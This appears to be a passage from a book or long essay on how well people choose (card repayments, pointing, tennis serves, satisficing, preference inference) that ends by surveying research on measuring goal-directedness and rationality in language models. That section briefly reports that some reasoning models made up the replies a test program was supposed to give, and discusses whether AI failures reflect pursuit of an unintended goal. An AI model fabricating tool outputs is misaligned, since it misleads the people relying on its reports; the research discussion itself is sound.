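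The cardholders had both interest rates on their statements, so these commuters didn't make the same mistake. A commuter who has never tried the other route doesn't know that it is better, and finding out may mean a slow morning. In the published version of the study, Larcom and colleagues conclude that search costs alone are unlikely to explain why so many people had not looked. The best route for a given person is also unknown, since she may care about crowds or a good place for breakfast as well as time. The strike shows only that some people preferred another route once they had tried it.

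### Pointing for money

People do much better when they have to point at a target quickly. In experiments by Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy, players had well under a second to touch a green circle on a screen. Touching the green circle earned money, but touching a red circle that partly overlapped it lost money. Because fingers don't land exactly where people aim them, players had to decide how far from the red circle to aim.

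We can work out the best aim for a simpler version with strips instead of circles. The green strip is 18 mm wide. A red strip covers its left third and extends well past its left edge. A touch on green earns $1, a touch on red loses $5, and a touch where they overlap does both. The player's touches scatter around her aim with a standard deviation of 4 mm.

| Where she aims | Average result per touch |
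|---|---|
| The middle of the green strip | Loses 16 cents |
| The middle of the part without red | Wins 60 cents |
| About 2 mm further right | Wins 73 cents |

The best aim depends on how steady the player is. If her touches scattered by only 2 mm, she should aim about half a millimetre to the right of the middle of the clear part. To choose well, she therefore has to allow for her own inaccuracy, though nobody gives her a figure for it.

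People came close to the highest earnings that their accuracy allowed. They did not gradually shift to a better aim point as they earned money, so they seem to have learned during earlier practice how much their finger movements vary, and to have used that knowledge straight away. *Decision Making, Movement Planning, and Statistical Decision Theory* (Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy, 2008) contrasts this with choices between gambles, where people often misjudge the chances of rare events and fail to maximise their average winnings.

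People don't always move efficiently, though. *Decision making in slow and rapid reaching* notes that people are good at choosing a path that allows for several possible targets, but rarely find the best strategy when deciding whether to pursue two targets or commit to one. In its experiment, people gave up some successes to save effort, which is not necessarily a mistake if the effort matters to them.

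People may also seem worse at gambles than at movement tasks partly because researchers score the two differently. A player who aims at the middle of the clear part in the example earns 82% of the maximum without considering the size of the penalty, so she does well when scored on her share of possible earnings. When researchers instead count how often people pick the better of two gambles, many people do badly even if their errors cost them little. In 2013 Andreas Jarvstad and colleagues matched the two kinds of task and scored them in the same way. The gap in performance largely disappeared, because people did better with gambles than the classic studies had suggested.

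### Where to serve in tennis

A tennis player can't serve in the same direction every time, because her opponent would soon wait there for the ball. Game theory makes the testable prediction that she will mix her serves so that she wins equally often in both directions. If she wins 70% of points when she serves to the left and 60% when she serves to the right, she should serve to the left more often. As the receiver comes to expect this, the server's win rate on the left will fall. Once the two rates are equal, she has no reason to change her mix. The players are in a Nash equilibrium when each one's strategy is the best reply to the other's.

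In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders found that top professional tennis players in championship matches won points about equally often whether they served to the receiver's left or right, as optimal play requires. People had usually failed such tests in laboratories. The players still switched direction too often to be perfectly unpredictable. With few matches, the test might also have missed modest differences in success.

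In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) addressed the concern about sample size by analysing nearly half a million tennis serves from over 3,000 matches. Men's success rates fitted the theory very closely, and women's somewhat less closely. Higher-ranked players fitted it more closely than lower-ranked ones.

In a more demanding test, *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) calculated that most elite servers could win significantly more often with a better strategy. They counted serves at the receiver's body as a third direction and allowed one serve to affect the next, because a player may serve more accurately when she repeats the same serve. Two directions can then win the same share of points now but differ in how much they help her win the game. They rejected the hypothesis that all serving strategies were equally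 successful.

Anderson and colleagues calculated the best reply to how receivers play now, so a server who adopted it might lose some of the gain as opponents adjusted. But in equilibrium there would be no such gain. Together, the two studies suggest that professionals have removed the obvious differences between left and right but miss subtler ones that depend on the score and on recent serves.

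### Why people do better at some of these tasks

| Task | Feedback | Practice | Stakes | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying cards | Monthly, with no sign of what another split would have cost | Monthly, often for years | About £65 a year with two cards | Any split above the minimums |
| Choosing a health plan | Slow, with no comparison to other plans | Usually once a year | Often over $500 a year | From two plans to dozens |
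| Commuting | Quick, but only for the route taken | Every working day | Time and comfort | Several routes |
| Pointing | Immediate | Hundreds of touches | Small sums per touch | Any point on the screen |
| Serving in tennis | Immediate, but noisy | Years of full-time play | Prize money and ranking | Three main directions |

The amount of money at stake doesn't explain why people do well in some of these tasks and badly in others. They aim well in pointing tasks for small change, but choose insurance badly when hundreds of dollars are at stake. The number of options doesn't explain it either. Players do well even though they can aim anywhere on the screen, while cardholders do badly even though they only have to notice which of two interest rates is higher. In the health-plan study, a shorter menu did not solve the problem.

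Practice alone seems to do little when people can't easily tell from the results whether they chose well, as with the cardholders who had not improved after ten months. Higher-ranked tennis players come closer to the theory, possibly because they have practised more. But they may rank higher partly because they choose their serves well, which weakens the evidence for practice.

The most popular explanation is that some tasks give better feedback than others. Someone doing the pointing task sees at once that she has touched the red, but a cardholder never sees the bill she would have had if she had paid differently. This explanation is plausible, but none of the field studies varied feedback while keeping the rest of the task the same. The strike study comes closest, because the strike made people try another route, but it can't separate the effect of seeing results quickly from the effect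 of learning that the other route existed.

Laboratory experiments have tested feedback more directly. When people choose repeatedly between a 70% and a 30% chance of winning, many pick the better option only about 70% of the time. They win about 58% of rounds instead of the 70% they could win by always choosing it, so quick feedback alone is evidently not enough. But in 2002 David Shanks, Richard Tunney and John McCarthy gave people large payments, regular and meaningful feedback and long training. Many then learned to choose the better option almost every time, and all three changes contributed. In a debt game that Moty Amar, Dan Ariely and colleagues published in 2011, players tended to pay off small debts first even when larger ones had higher interest rates. They reduced their total debt faster when the researchers drew their attention to the interest each debt had built up.

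The source of the uncertainty may also matter. Maloney and colleagues reported in 2007 that players stopped aiming well when the screen areas stayed fixed but paid out at random. They still had immediate feedback and plenty of practice, but they could no longer rely on their knowledge of how much their own finger movements vary. However, people also chose well between two pairs of circles when they answered by pressing a key, so the advantage doesn't depend on making the decision through a movement.

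Telling people about a loss once may change little. In 2011 James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian studied American employees over 59½, who could save enough to collect their employer's full pension contribution and then withdraw the money without a penalty. At the average firm, 36% of those eligible did not collect it all and lost 1.6% of their pay. When the researchers explained the loss to some of them in a survey, their saving rose by only 0.67% of income, which could easily have been chance.

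## Choosing well within limits of time and attention

A person who examines every option before choosing can end up worse off than someone who stops early, because examining options takes time. Expected utility theory doesn't account for that time. Herbert Simon objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that the theory requires people to know what each option could lead to, rank all the results and do the necessary calculations. He saw no evidence that anyone does or could do this when a choice is at all complicated.

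Simon describes a man selling a house who receives offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before he hears the next. The man decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. He would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but he never gets to choose between the two. Psychologists call his threshold an aspiration level. Taking the first option that reaches it, whether an offer for a house or a jar of jam, is called satisficing.

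A threshold can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ ways to play the next sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game. When he looked only for lines that led to a clearly won position, and then checked the opponent's replies, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of the two positions he tried.

### When stopping early is best

A satisficer still needs a sensible threshold. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, offer a way to work one out, which is to judge each method of choosing by what it brings in minus what it costs to use:

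value of a method = expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and attention it takes

The resource-rational method is the one with the highest value among those that a human brain can carry out.

Suppose a woman can choose from ten electricity tariffs. Each would save her between £0 and £100, with every amount equally likely, and working out the saving on one tariff takes effort she values at £10. If she checks *n* tariffs, the best of them will save her an average of £100 × *n*/(*n* + 1).

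| Tariffs checked | Average saving from the best one | Cost of checking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50.00 | £10 | £40.00 |
| 2 | £66.67 | £20 | £46.67 |
| 3 | £75.00 | £30 | £45.00 |
| 4 | £80.00 | £40 | £40.00 |
| 10 | £90.91 | £100 | −£9.09 |

If she has to fix the number in advance, she should check two and ignore the other eight.

She can do better by deciding after each check whether to continue. Say the first tariff would save her £40. Checking another would improve on that by £18 on average, which is more than the £10 of effort it takes. If the second would save her £70, a third would improve on it by only £4.50 on average, so she should stop. At a saving of about £55, the average improvement from another check equals the £10 of effort. Taking the first tariff that saves at least £55 gives her an average net gain of about £55, and she usually stops after one or two checks.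 So satisficing is the best method here, and the cost of checking determines the threshold. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof by Andrew Caplin and colleagues that the same holds for a certain class of problems in which information is costly.

She doesn't have to do this calculation, which would itself take effort. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, childhood development and experience have mostly supplied people with suitable rules.

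Her method will sometimes make her look inconsistent. If one tariff saves £70 and another £90, she takes whichever she comes to first. An economist who knew only that both were on the list would see her choose the £70 tariff one year and the £90 tariff the next. She could avoid this by checking all ten tariffs every time, but the time and effort would be worth far more to her than the £20 she occasionally misses.

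### How much does inconsistency cost?

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig doubt that inconsistency generally harms people much. They use "coherence" for a range of rules, including transitivity and the rules of probability, and they searched the research literature for evidence that breaking these rules leaves people worse off.

| Rule | Publications found | Evidence that breaking it is costly |
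|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 107 | No case of anyone losing money over and over through cyclic choices |
| Same preference when choosing and when pricing | 1,036 | Four studies tested for a cost, and people soon learned to reduce it |
| Adding an option doesn't reverse a preference between two others | 200 | None |
| Same preference however the outcomes are worded | 11, plus several hundred from an earlier review and papers citing it | A few negotiation studies in which deals could affect students' grades |

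They also asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples. They were pointed to ten studies and thought only one was worth a closer look. In that study, people placed bets that broke a rule of probability, but the bets were hypothetical.

Chu and Chu's money pump experiment was one of the four studies on choosing and pricing. In another, Todd Cherry and colleagues (2003) initially found preference reversals in 33% of cases. The rate halved after three rounds of trading against the participants and was below 5% after nine.

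Some inconsistency may even be useful. Arkes and colleagues describe a model by Alasdair Houston and colleagues of an animal trying to survive the winter. The animal uses one unit of energy each period and can feed in one of three places.

- Place A is free of predators, and the animal finds just enough food there on average to break even.
- In place B it gains a tenth of a unit on average, but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed.
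- In place C the danger is the same as in B, but it gains half a unit.

At moderate energy reserves, the animal survives best if it picks B over A, C over B, and A over C. The likely reason is that the same places will be there tomorrow. An animal with C nearby can stay safe in A for now, because it could recover quickly in C if it ran low. With only B to fall back on, recovery is slow and it has to start earlier. (The cycle disappears if we describe the options as "A, with C in reserve" and "A, with B in reserve".)

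Arkes and colleagues also question whether consistent beliefs are more accurate than inconsistent ones. They cite Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), who asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about the PSA test for prostate cancer. If a man believes that 10% of men have the cancer, that the test detects 80% of cases, and that it wrongly flags 20% of healthy men, then to be consistent he must put the chance of cancer after a positive result at 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. But his figures could be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Across the group, consistency and accuracy had zero correlation, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

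This is good evidence that one can occur without the other. It is weaker evidence that inconsistency does no harm. Berg and colleagues found that the men's beliefs didn't explain whether they had taken the test, so inconsistent beliefs are unlikely to have made that decision noticeably worse.

### Losses that nobody points out

The literature search has a similar weakness. In nearly all of the 1,036 publications, researchers never looked for losses from inconsistency, so the publications can't show that there were none. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge this, adding that researchers may have assumed the losses were obvious, or may have found none and not published. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosophical argument is only that people who break the rules would pay for something they could have kept for free "in some possible situation", so it doesn't depend on whether such losses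 have been found. But anyone who wants to know whether inconsistency harms actual people does need to look for them.

In the four studies that did look, people learned because the experimenter took their money in front of them, several times in a row. Everyday losses are often harder to notice, and some are large. The employees who picked dominated health plans overspent by 24% of their premiums, and most kept their plans the next year. The British cardholders were no better at dividing repayments after ten months.

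Arkes and colleagues could reply that these are failures to deal with the world, not failures of consistency. They say something similar about investors swayed by the weather, whose behaviour may be costly without breaking any rule of coherence. The reply is partly persuasive, since a woman who always splits her repayments in proportion to her balances follows one rule consistently. But an employee who chooses a plan that leaves her with less money whatever happens is acting against a preference for more money over less, which most employees undoubtedly have. So breaking at least one basic rule, dominance, can be expensive for years. For cycles and changed answers, the best evidence of harm outside the laboratory is the link between consistency scores and wealth in the Dutch panel, and that link may have other causes.

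### Planning a route through hidden rewards

Because thinking takes time and effort, some of these losses might be excusable if people generally use their thinking time well. Experimenters can test this by making each step of the thinking visible and attaching a penalty to it. In one experiment, 95 people moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web in each of 25 rounds. Each of the web's 16 circles hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving, a player could click on circles to see what they held, starting with those next to the spider and working outwards. Every click froze the screen for three seconds.

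Under the resource-rational model, a player opens the circle most likely to lead to a better route, and stops when no further click is expected to improve the route enough to be worth making. For each person, the experimenters estimated how much improvement was enough. They compared this model with others, including 48 combinations of rules of thumb, such as exploring the most promising route first or stopping once a route looked good enough. Some of these combinations had as many as nine adjustable numbers and could have fitted almost any pattern of clicks, so the experimenters fitted each model to part of a person's clicks and scored it on how well it predicted the rest.

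The resource-rational model best predicted the behaviour of 45 people, some version of exploring the most promising route first best predicted that of 41, and other models best predicted that of the remaining 9. The first two are hard to tell apart because exploring the most promising route first is close to optimal in this web. On average, people earned 4.94 points more per round than random clicking would have earned, and 0.92 fewer than the best possible with the same number of clicks.

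A later version with 291 new people gave a clearer test. They could open any circle at any time, and for some of them the possible gains and losses tripled with each step, so the largest were at the end of the route. It then makes sense to look at the end first, and these people were most likely to click there first. But when the amounts were equally large at every step, people worked forwards from the spider more often than the model predicted, in 92.4% of clicks compared with 75.5%.

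So people can search efficiently and change how they search when the task changes. But the screen made this easier by keeping every revealed number in view, so they didn't have to remember anything, and by showing what each click cost. Someone comparing insurance plans in her head has neither advantage.

### Can a cost be found to excuse anything?

The experimenters saw that people preferred to work forwards, so they added that bias to their model, which then fitted much better. Lieder and Griffiths recommend this kind of revision in the last of their five steps, where researchers compare the model with people's behaviour and, if the two differ, revise their assumptions about the task or people's mental limits. The risk is that researchers could keep adding mental limits to the model until any behaviour counted as efficient.

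Checking two tariffs is best for the woman if each check costs her between £8.33 and £16.67. Checking only one is best if a check costs between £16.67 and £50, and checking all ten is best if it costs less than 91 pence. Some cost would make any number of checks optimal, so we learn nothing about how well she chooses from seeing her choose once.

One way to avoid this is to measure the cost separately, by asking how much we would have to pay her to check a tariff for somebody else. If the answer is £10 and she checks seven for herself, she is checking too many. In some laboratory tasks, the rules fix how much people lose by taking longer. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as they can. Each extra second of looking makes an error less likely but delays the next chance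 to earn points. Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen (2014) compared people's choices with the best possible trade-off and found that people looked for too long. A dislike of making mistakes could explain this, but that would need its own evidence.

Another way is to keep the estimated cost fixed and predict what the person will do in a new situation. If a check costs the woman £10 and the tariffs could now save her up to £400, she should check five instead of two. If she still checks two, the cost of checking was the wrong explanation. That explanation fails a similar test with the cardholders, because those with far more to lose divided their repayments no better. The preference for working forwards did somewhat better, because it appeared again when other people planned a road trip by looking up hotel prices.

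Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They present their approach as a way to build models, not as a new standard for judging people.

### One cup of tea, three explanations

The trouble with costs is part of a wider problem. What a person does depends on both what she wants and how well she pursues it, but an observer sees only what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) came to this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by asking how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They treat a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents how much she wants each outcome, and a planner, which turns any set of wants into actions.

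Suppose a woman in a canteen takes tea when she could have had coffee.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Tea (tea counts 1, coffee 0) | She takes what she wants most | Tea |
| Neither (both count 0) | She takes tea whatever she wants | Tea |
| Not to have tea (tea counts −1, coffee 0) | She takes what she wants least | Tea |

Watching her for longer doesn't help. If she has coffee on Fridays, perhaps she wants coffee on Fridays, or her fixed routine includes it, or she dislikes coffee on Fridays and chooses what she dislikes. Shah's argument that any behaviour maximises something relied on inventing a peculiar goal to match the behaviour. Here the goal can be an ordinary one, such as wanting coffee, because any behaviour that doesn't fit it can be attributed to the planner.

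Most people would rule out the third explanation because it seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out, and reason as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce everything she does, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour alone.
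2. Given that program, each explanation in the table needs only a few more lines, for example "count whatever she does as 1 and everything else as 0, then take the highest".
3. These explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A sensible explanation would say that she mostly takes what she wants but has certain biases. It has to specify how strong each bias is, so it is probably longer.
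5. Even the sensible explanation has an opposite of almost the same length, in which she wants the reverse of everything and always acts against her wants. Writing it takes two extra minus signs.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character. Given that assumption, they prove every step except the fourth, which they call a conjecture and support with informal arguments. One is that people disagree about which choices are rational, as they do over Allais's problem, so settling on one account of someone's biases requires information that her behaviour doesn't contain. Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity is still not enough to identify a person's goals, because the fifth step shows that it can't be used to distinguish them from their opposites.

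### What narrows the choice

Yet people judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone.

Programs that infer people's goals usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones. In the standard version, the chance of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If tea is worth 1 to the woman and coffee 0, she takes tea 73% of the time. This assumption rules out a person who always takes what she wants least. But it treats mistakes as random, so it goes wrong when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. For example, given data on a cardholder who splits her repayments badly every month, a program would infer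 that she likes paying interest.

In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman instead inferred a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the immediate future. Suppose a man on his way to the gym walks past a bakery, goes in and buys a pastry. If he had wanted a pastry all along, he could have gone to the bakery next to his house. His route makes more sense if he set out wanting exercise and gave in when he smelled the bread. Their method depends on the researcher thinking of the right bias beforehand. A later method, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts with the assumption that people are noisily rational and uses their behaviour to learn how they depart from that assumption. This method needs no list of biases, but the person must still be fairly close to rational.

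Asking people what they want provides more data, but their answers are also behaviour, and an observer has to decide how far to trust them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgments of their own values change with the order of the questions. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people conflicts between their choices and a rule they had accepted, some changed their choices and others dropped the rule. To infer people's goals from these revisions, we have to assume that their second thoughts are closer to what they want than their first ones.

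How much we have to assume about a person's goals depends on what we claim about their choice. Suppose an employee paid $600 more for insurance that could save her at most $500. We can say she chose badly if we assume only that she would rather have more money than less. But we can't say that a man who stops at the bakery every day is failing to do what he really wants until we decide which of his conflicting wishes counts as his goal.

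## Measuring goal-directedness in people and in AI systems

An observer watching a language model, an AI program that produces text, has the same difficulty as one watching the man at the bakery. She can see what it does but has to infer whether it is pursuing a goal, and how fully. Since 2024, AI researchers have proposed several numerical measures of goal-directedness. Some need only a record of behaviour, so in principle they work for people too.

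### How much a goal helps to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may say something has a goal when this helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a calculation. In their example, a mouse has a piece of cheese to its left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

1. Assume that the mouse wants the cheese, and write down how such a mouse would behave at every level of success, from moving at random to never missing. At each level, keep the behaviour as random as that level allows, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse.
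2. Pick the level that best predicts what this mouse did. Here it is the one at which a mouse finds the cheese 80% of the time.
3. Score the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's moves: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the score of a prediction that gives both directions an equal chance, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

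A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative for anything that does worse than chance. Without this change, a person who always takes what she wants most gets the same score as one who always takes what she wants least.

To apply the measure to people, we need only their recorded choices and a candidate goal. The people who played the slips-of-action task with fruit, for example, pressed for 81% of the valuable boxes and held back from 69% of the devalued ones. If there were equally many boxes of each kind, and mistakes of both kinds cost the same, they were right 75% of the time, which gives a score of about 0.13. (Scoring each player separately and then averaging would give at least that much, because the score rises faster as play becomes more accurate.)

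That is only an illustration. MacDermott and colleagues demonstrate the measure on small simulated problems and report no scores for people. We also could not compare the players' 0.13 with an AI system's score on a different task, because the highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and options. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 1.39 for two such choices in a row.

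The measure also does not account for ability. A mouse with no sense of smell would score 0 however much it wanted the cheese, and some of the players' mistakes probably came from poor memory.

### Dividing what was achieved by what was possible

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make ability part of the definition. Their measure, capability-conditioned goal-directedness, is how much of what an agent could achieve with its abilities it does achieve on a given goal:

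goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Each result is an average over many attempts. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks in front of it. Two blocks picked at random would reach 15 cm on average, the model would reach 18 cm if it made full use of its ability, and it actually reaches 17.25 cm. Its score is (17.25 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.75. A score of 1 means full use, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's ability. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measuring allows.

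The hard part is finding the 18. In the experiment, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model could measure any block as often as it liked by typing a command. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so one measurement of a 7.5 cm block was typically out by about 0.75 cm. Averaging four would halve that. Everitt and colleagues worked out what the model could achieve as follows:

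1. Ask the model for the height of one block and nothing else, and record how far off its answer is. Repeat this many times.
2. In a simulation, take the blocks from the tower task and add one of the recorded errors to the true height of each.
3. Stack the two blocks that now look tallest, and note how tall the tower really is. The average over 10,000 simulations is the result with full use of ability.

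They used the same approach for three other tasks, testing the model separately on each skill that the task required.

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure three to five blocks and stack the two tallest |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Work out the two equal towers and build them, although a fifth of its actions were replaced by random ones and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appeared |
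| Combined | The same, but with blocks of unknown height that it had to measure first |

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their small shortfalls on the two measuring tasks could have been due to chance.

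The score differed from plain performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but those two models did it about as well as their separate skills allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building towers to order, yet no better than the others at the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something lasting about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement, its towers were not as good as its measuring skill allowed.

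A model may score low because it was also pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring every block ten times. The woman who checks only two of ten electricity tariffs can still have the goal of saving money, since each check takes effort. Likewise, a model that balances the tower's height against the length of its answer could score 0.75, because the formula counts only the height.

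The score also depends on the model doing its best when it has only one block to measure. If it stops early there too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high. They assume that a small task needs less goal-directedness than a large one. This is plausible, and the drop in the number of measurements supports it but doesn't prove it.

The eight models are old, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the replies that the program was supposed to give. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on 115 questions that called for an expensive research step. The necessary steps cost about 322 units, but the model bought the research only once with a budget of 370 units and three times with 644. This looks like the same reluctance to gather information, but without a separate test of ability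 we can't tell whether GPT-5.4 failed to use a skill or failed to see that the question needed research.

Everitt and colleagues tested no people, so their study has no human score to compare with the models' scores. An experimenter could get one by asking a person to estimate the height of single blocks and then build the tower, and applying the same formula. The pointing experiments of Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy, in which people came close to the best result their accuracy allowed, already have much of this design. But a fast, well-practised movement is very different from measuring blocks by typed command, so it would be unfair to conclude from the two results that people use more of their ability than models do.

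### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

A system can miss its target in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, take repeated mistakes as a sign that a system may be pursuing the wrong goal, and varying mistakes as a sign that it is a "hot mess" with no consistent goal. They divide its error in two:

error = bias² + variance

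error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 10 and a system answers 11 and then 15. Its average answer is 13, which is 3 too high, so bias² is 9. Each answer lies 2 from that average, so the variance is 4. Its error is 13 and its error-incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31. A system that answered 13 both times would score 0, and one that answered 8 and then 12 would score 1. (For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used versions of this formula for probabilities.)

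Researchers put the same questions to each model at least 30 times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why their mistakes are less consistent when they reason for longer. To test this, Hägele and colleagues compared answers with longer and shorter reasoning to the same question. Mistakes were clearly less consistent among the answers with longer reasoning, although accuracy was about the same. Yet when the researchers gave models a larger allowance for reasoning, mistakes became slightly more consistent. Perhaps long reasoning is a sign that the model's reasoning went off track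 on that attempt, rather than the cause of the inconsistency.

The results for model size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their mistakes were as inconsistent as those of smaller models, or slightly more so. Hägele and colleagues now say there is no consistent relationship between a model's intelligence and how incoherent its errors are. They still take their findings as some evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

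The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this conclusion depends on the everyday meaning of "incoherent", which the formula doesn't capture. Under the formula, a rock or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost totally incoherent, although it is hardly ever wrong. The post also argues that a small model's consistent mistakes may come from a lack of ability and so be no evidence about its goals.

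In a reply below the post, a member of the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They also conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for advanced AI.

Applying the formula to a person shows how serious the objection is. Suppose a player's touches in the pointing game scatter with a standard deviation of 4 mm, and she aims 2 mm to the left of the best point. Her bias² is 4 and her variance is 16, so her error-incoherence is 16/20, or 0.8. If she corrects her aim, she earns more money and her bias falls to zero, but her error-incoherence rises to 1. She gets the highest possible incoherence score when she is pursuing the money as well as her hand allows, because the score measures the random share of her remaining error, and all of that error is now random.

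Measuring a person in this way is easy with pointing but much harder with exam questions, because a person who hears the same question 30 times remembers her earlier answers, while each run of a model starts afresh. Asking 30 different people doesn't solve the problem, because their answers vary partly with what they know. Hägele and colleagues did not test people on their tasks. The paper's only evidence about people is an older survey of opinions on how intelligent and coherent various people, animals and machines are, which doesn't measure anyone's errors.

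### Testing language models against the axioms

The consistency tests that economists use on people are the easiest to apply to language models, because a researcher can give a model the same budgets and calculate the same scores. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, food, and sharing with others. Its mean consistency score (CCEI) was above 0.997 in all four, which is higher than people score in comparable experiments.

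That victory is limited evidence of goal-directedness. GPT-3.5 was a weak model even by 2024 standards, too unreliable to be trusted with a household's finances. Andrews points out that each test involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. A model can also pass by applying a simple rule such as an even split, just as people do. The score also depends on the instructions. A 2025 study by Wen found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made it violate GARP considerably more often.

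Models have done worse on stricter tests. Tak and colleagues (2026), according to Andrews, tested models against the four axioms of expected utility and found widespread violations, though models that reasoned for longer did substantially better. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed that violations can be costly by constructing money pumps that exploit the models' cyclic preferences.

Results depend on how researchers test each axiom. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) counts a model's preferences as incomplete if it answers "undecidable", or if its answer changes when the two options swap places. For the independence axiom, it tells the model to act as an agent that maximises money. This gives the model a utility function, so a pass shows that the model can apply that function but doesn't show that it has stable preferences of its own. The people who answered Allais's questions received no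 such instruction, so their results are not comparable with the model's.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave the models no such goal. They asked twelve models to choose between two investments, each described by its expected return and risk, and to reply with a single letter. This prevented the models from reasoning first and let the researchers examine how the choice comes about. A language model gives every possible next piece of text, or token, a numerical score and picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. If "A" scores one point more than "B", the model picks A over B 73% of the time at the standard setting for randomness.

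This is exactly the random utility model that economists use for people, with the scores as utilities. In a person the utilities are hidden, and an economist has to estimate them from her choices. In a model whose workings are public, the researcher can read them off. (For the others, Buchanan and Foster mostly had to repeat the question and count the answers.)

Every model ranked an investment with a higher return and lower risk above one that was worse on both counts. The other results were more mixed. In this selection, 1 is the best score in every column.

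| Model | Rankings are transitive | Treats identical options alike | Odds stay the same when a worse third option is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

(The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, which disagrees with its own figure for Claude 4.5 Haiku.)

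When both letters stood for the same investment, most models strongly favoured one letter. This is harmless in itself, because the buyer gets the same investment either way. The last column is more worrying, because a score of 0.5 there means that adding a third investment, worse than the other two, changed the odds between them threefold. Buchanan and Foster argue that the order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable but their strength does not, so the instability changes choices only when two options are close.

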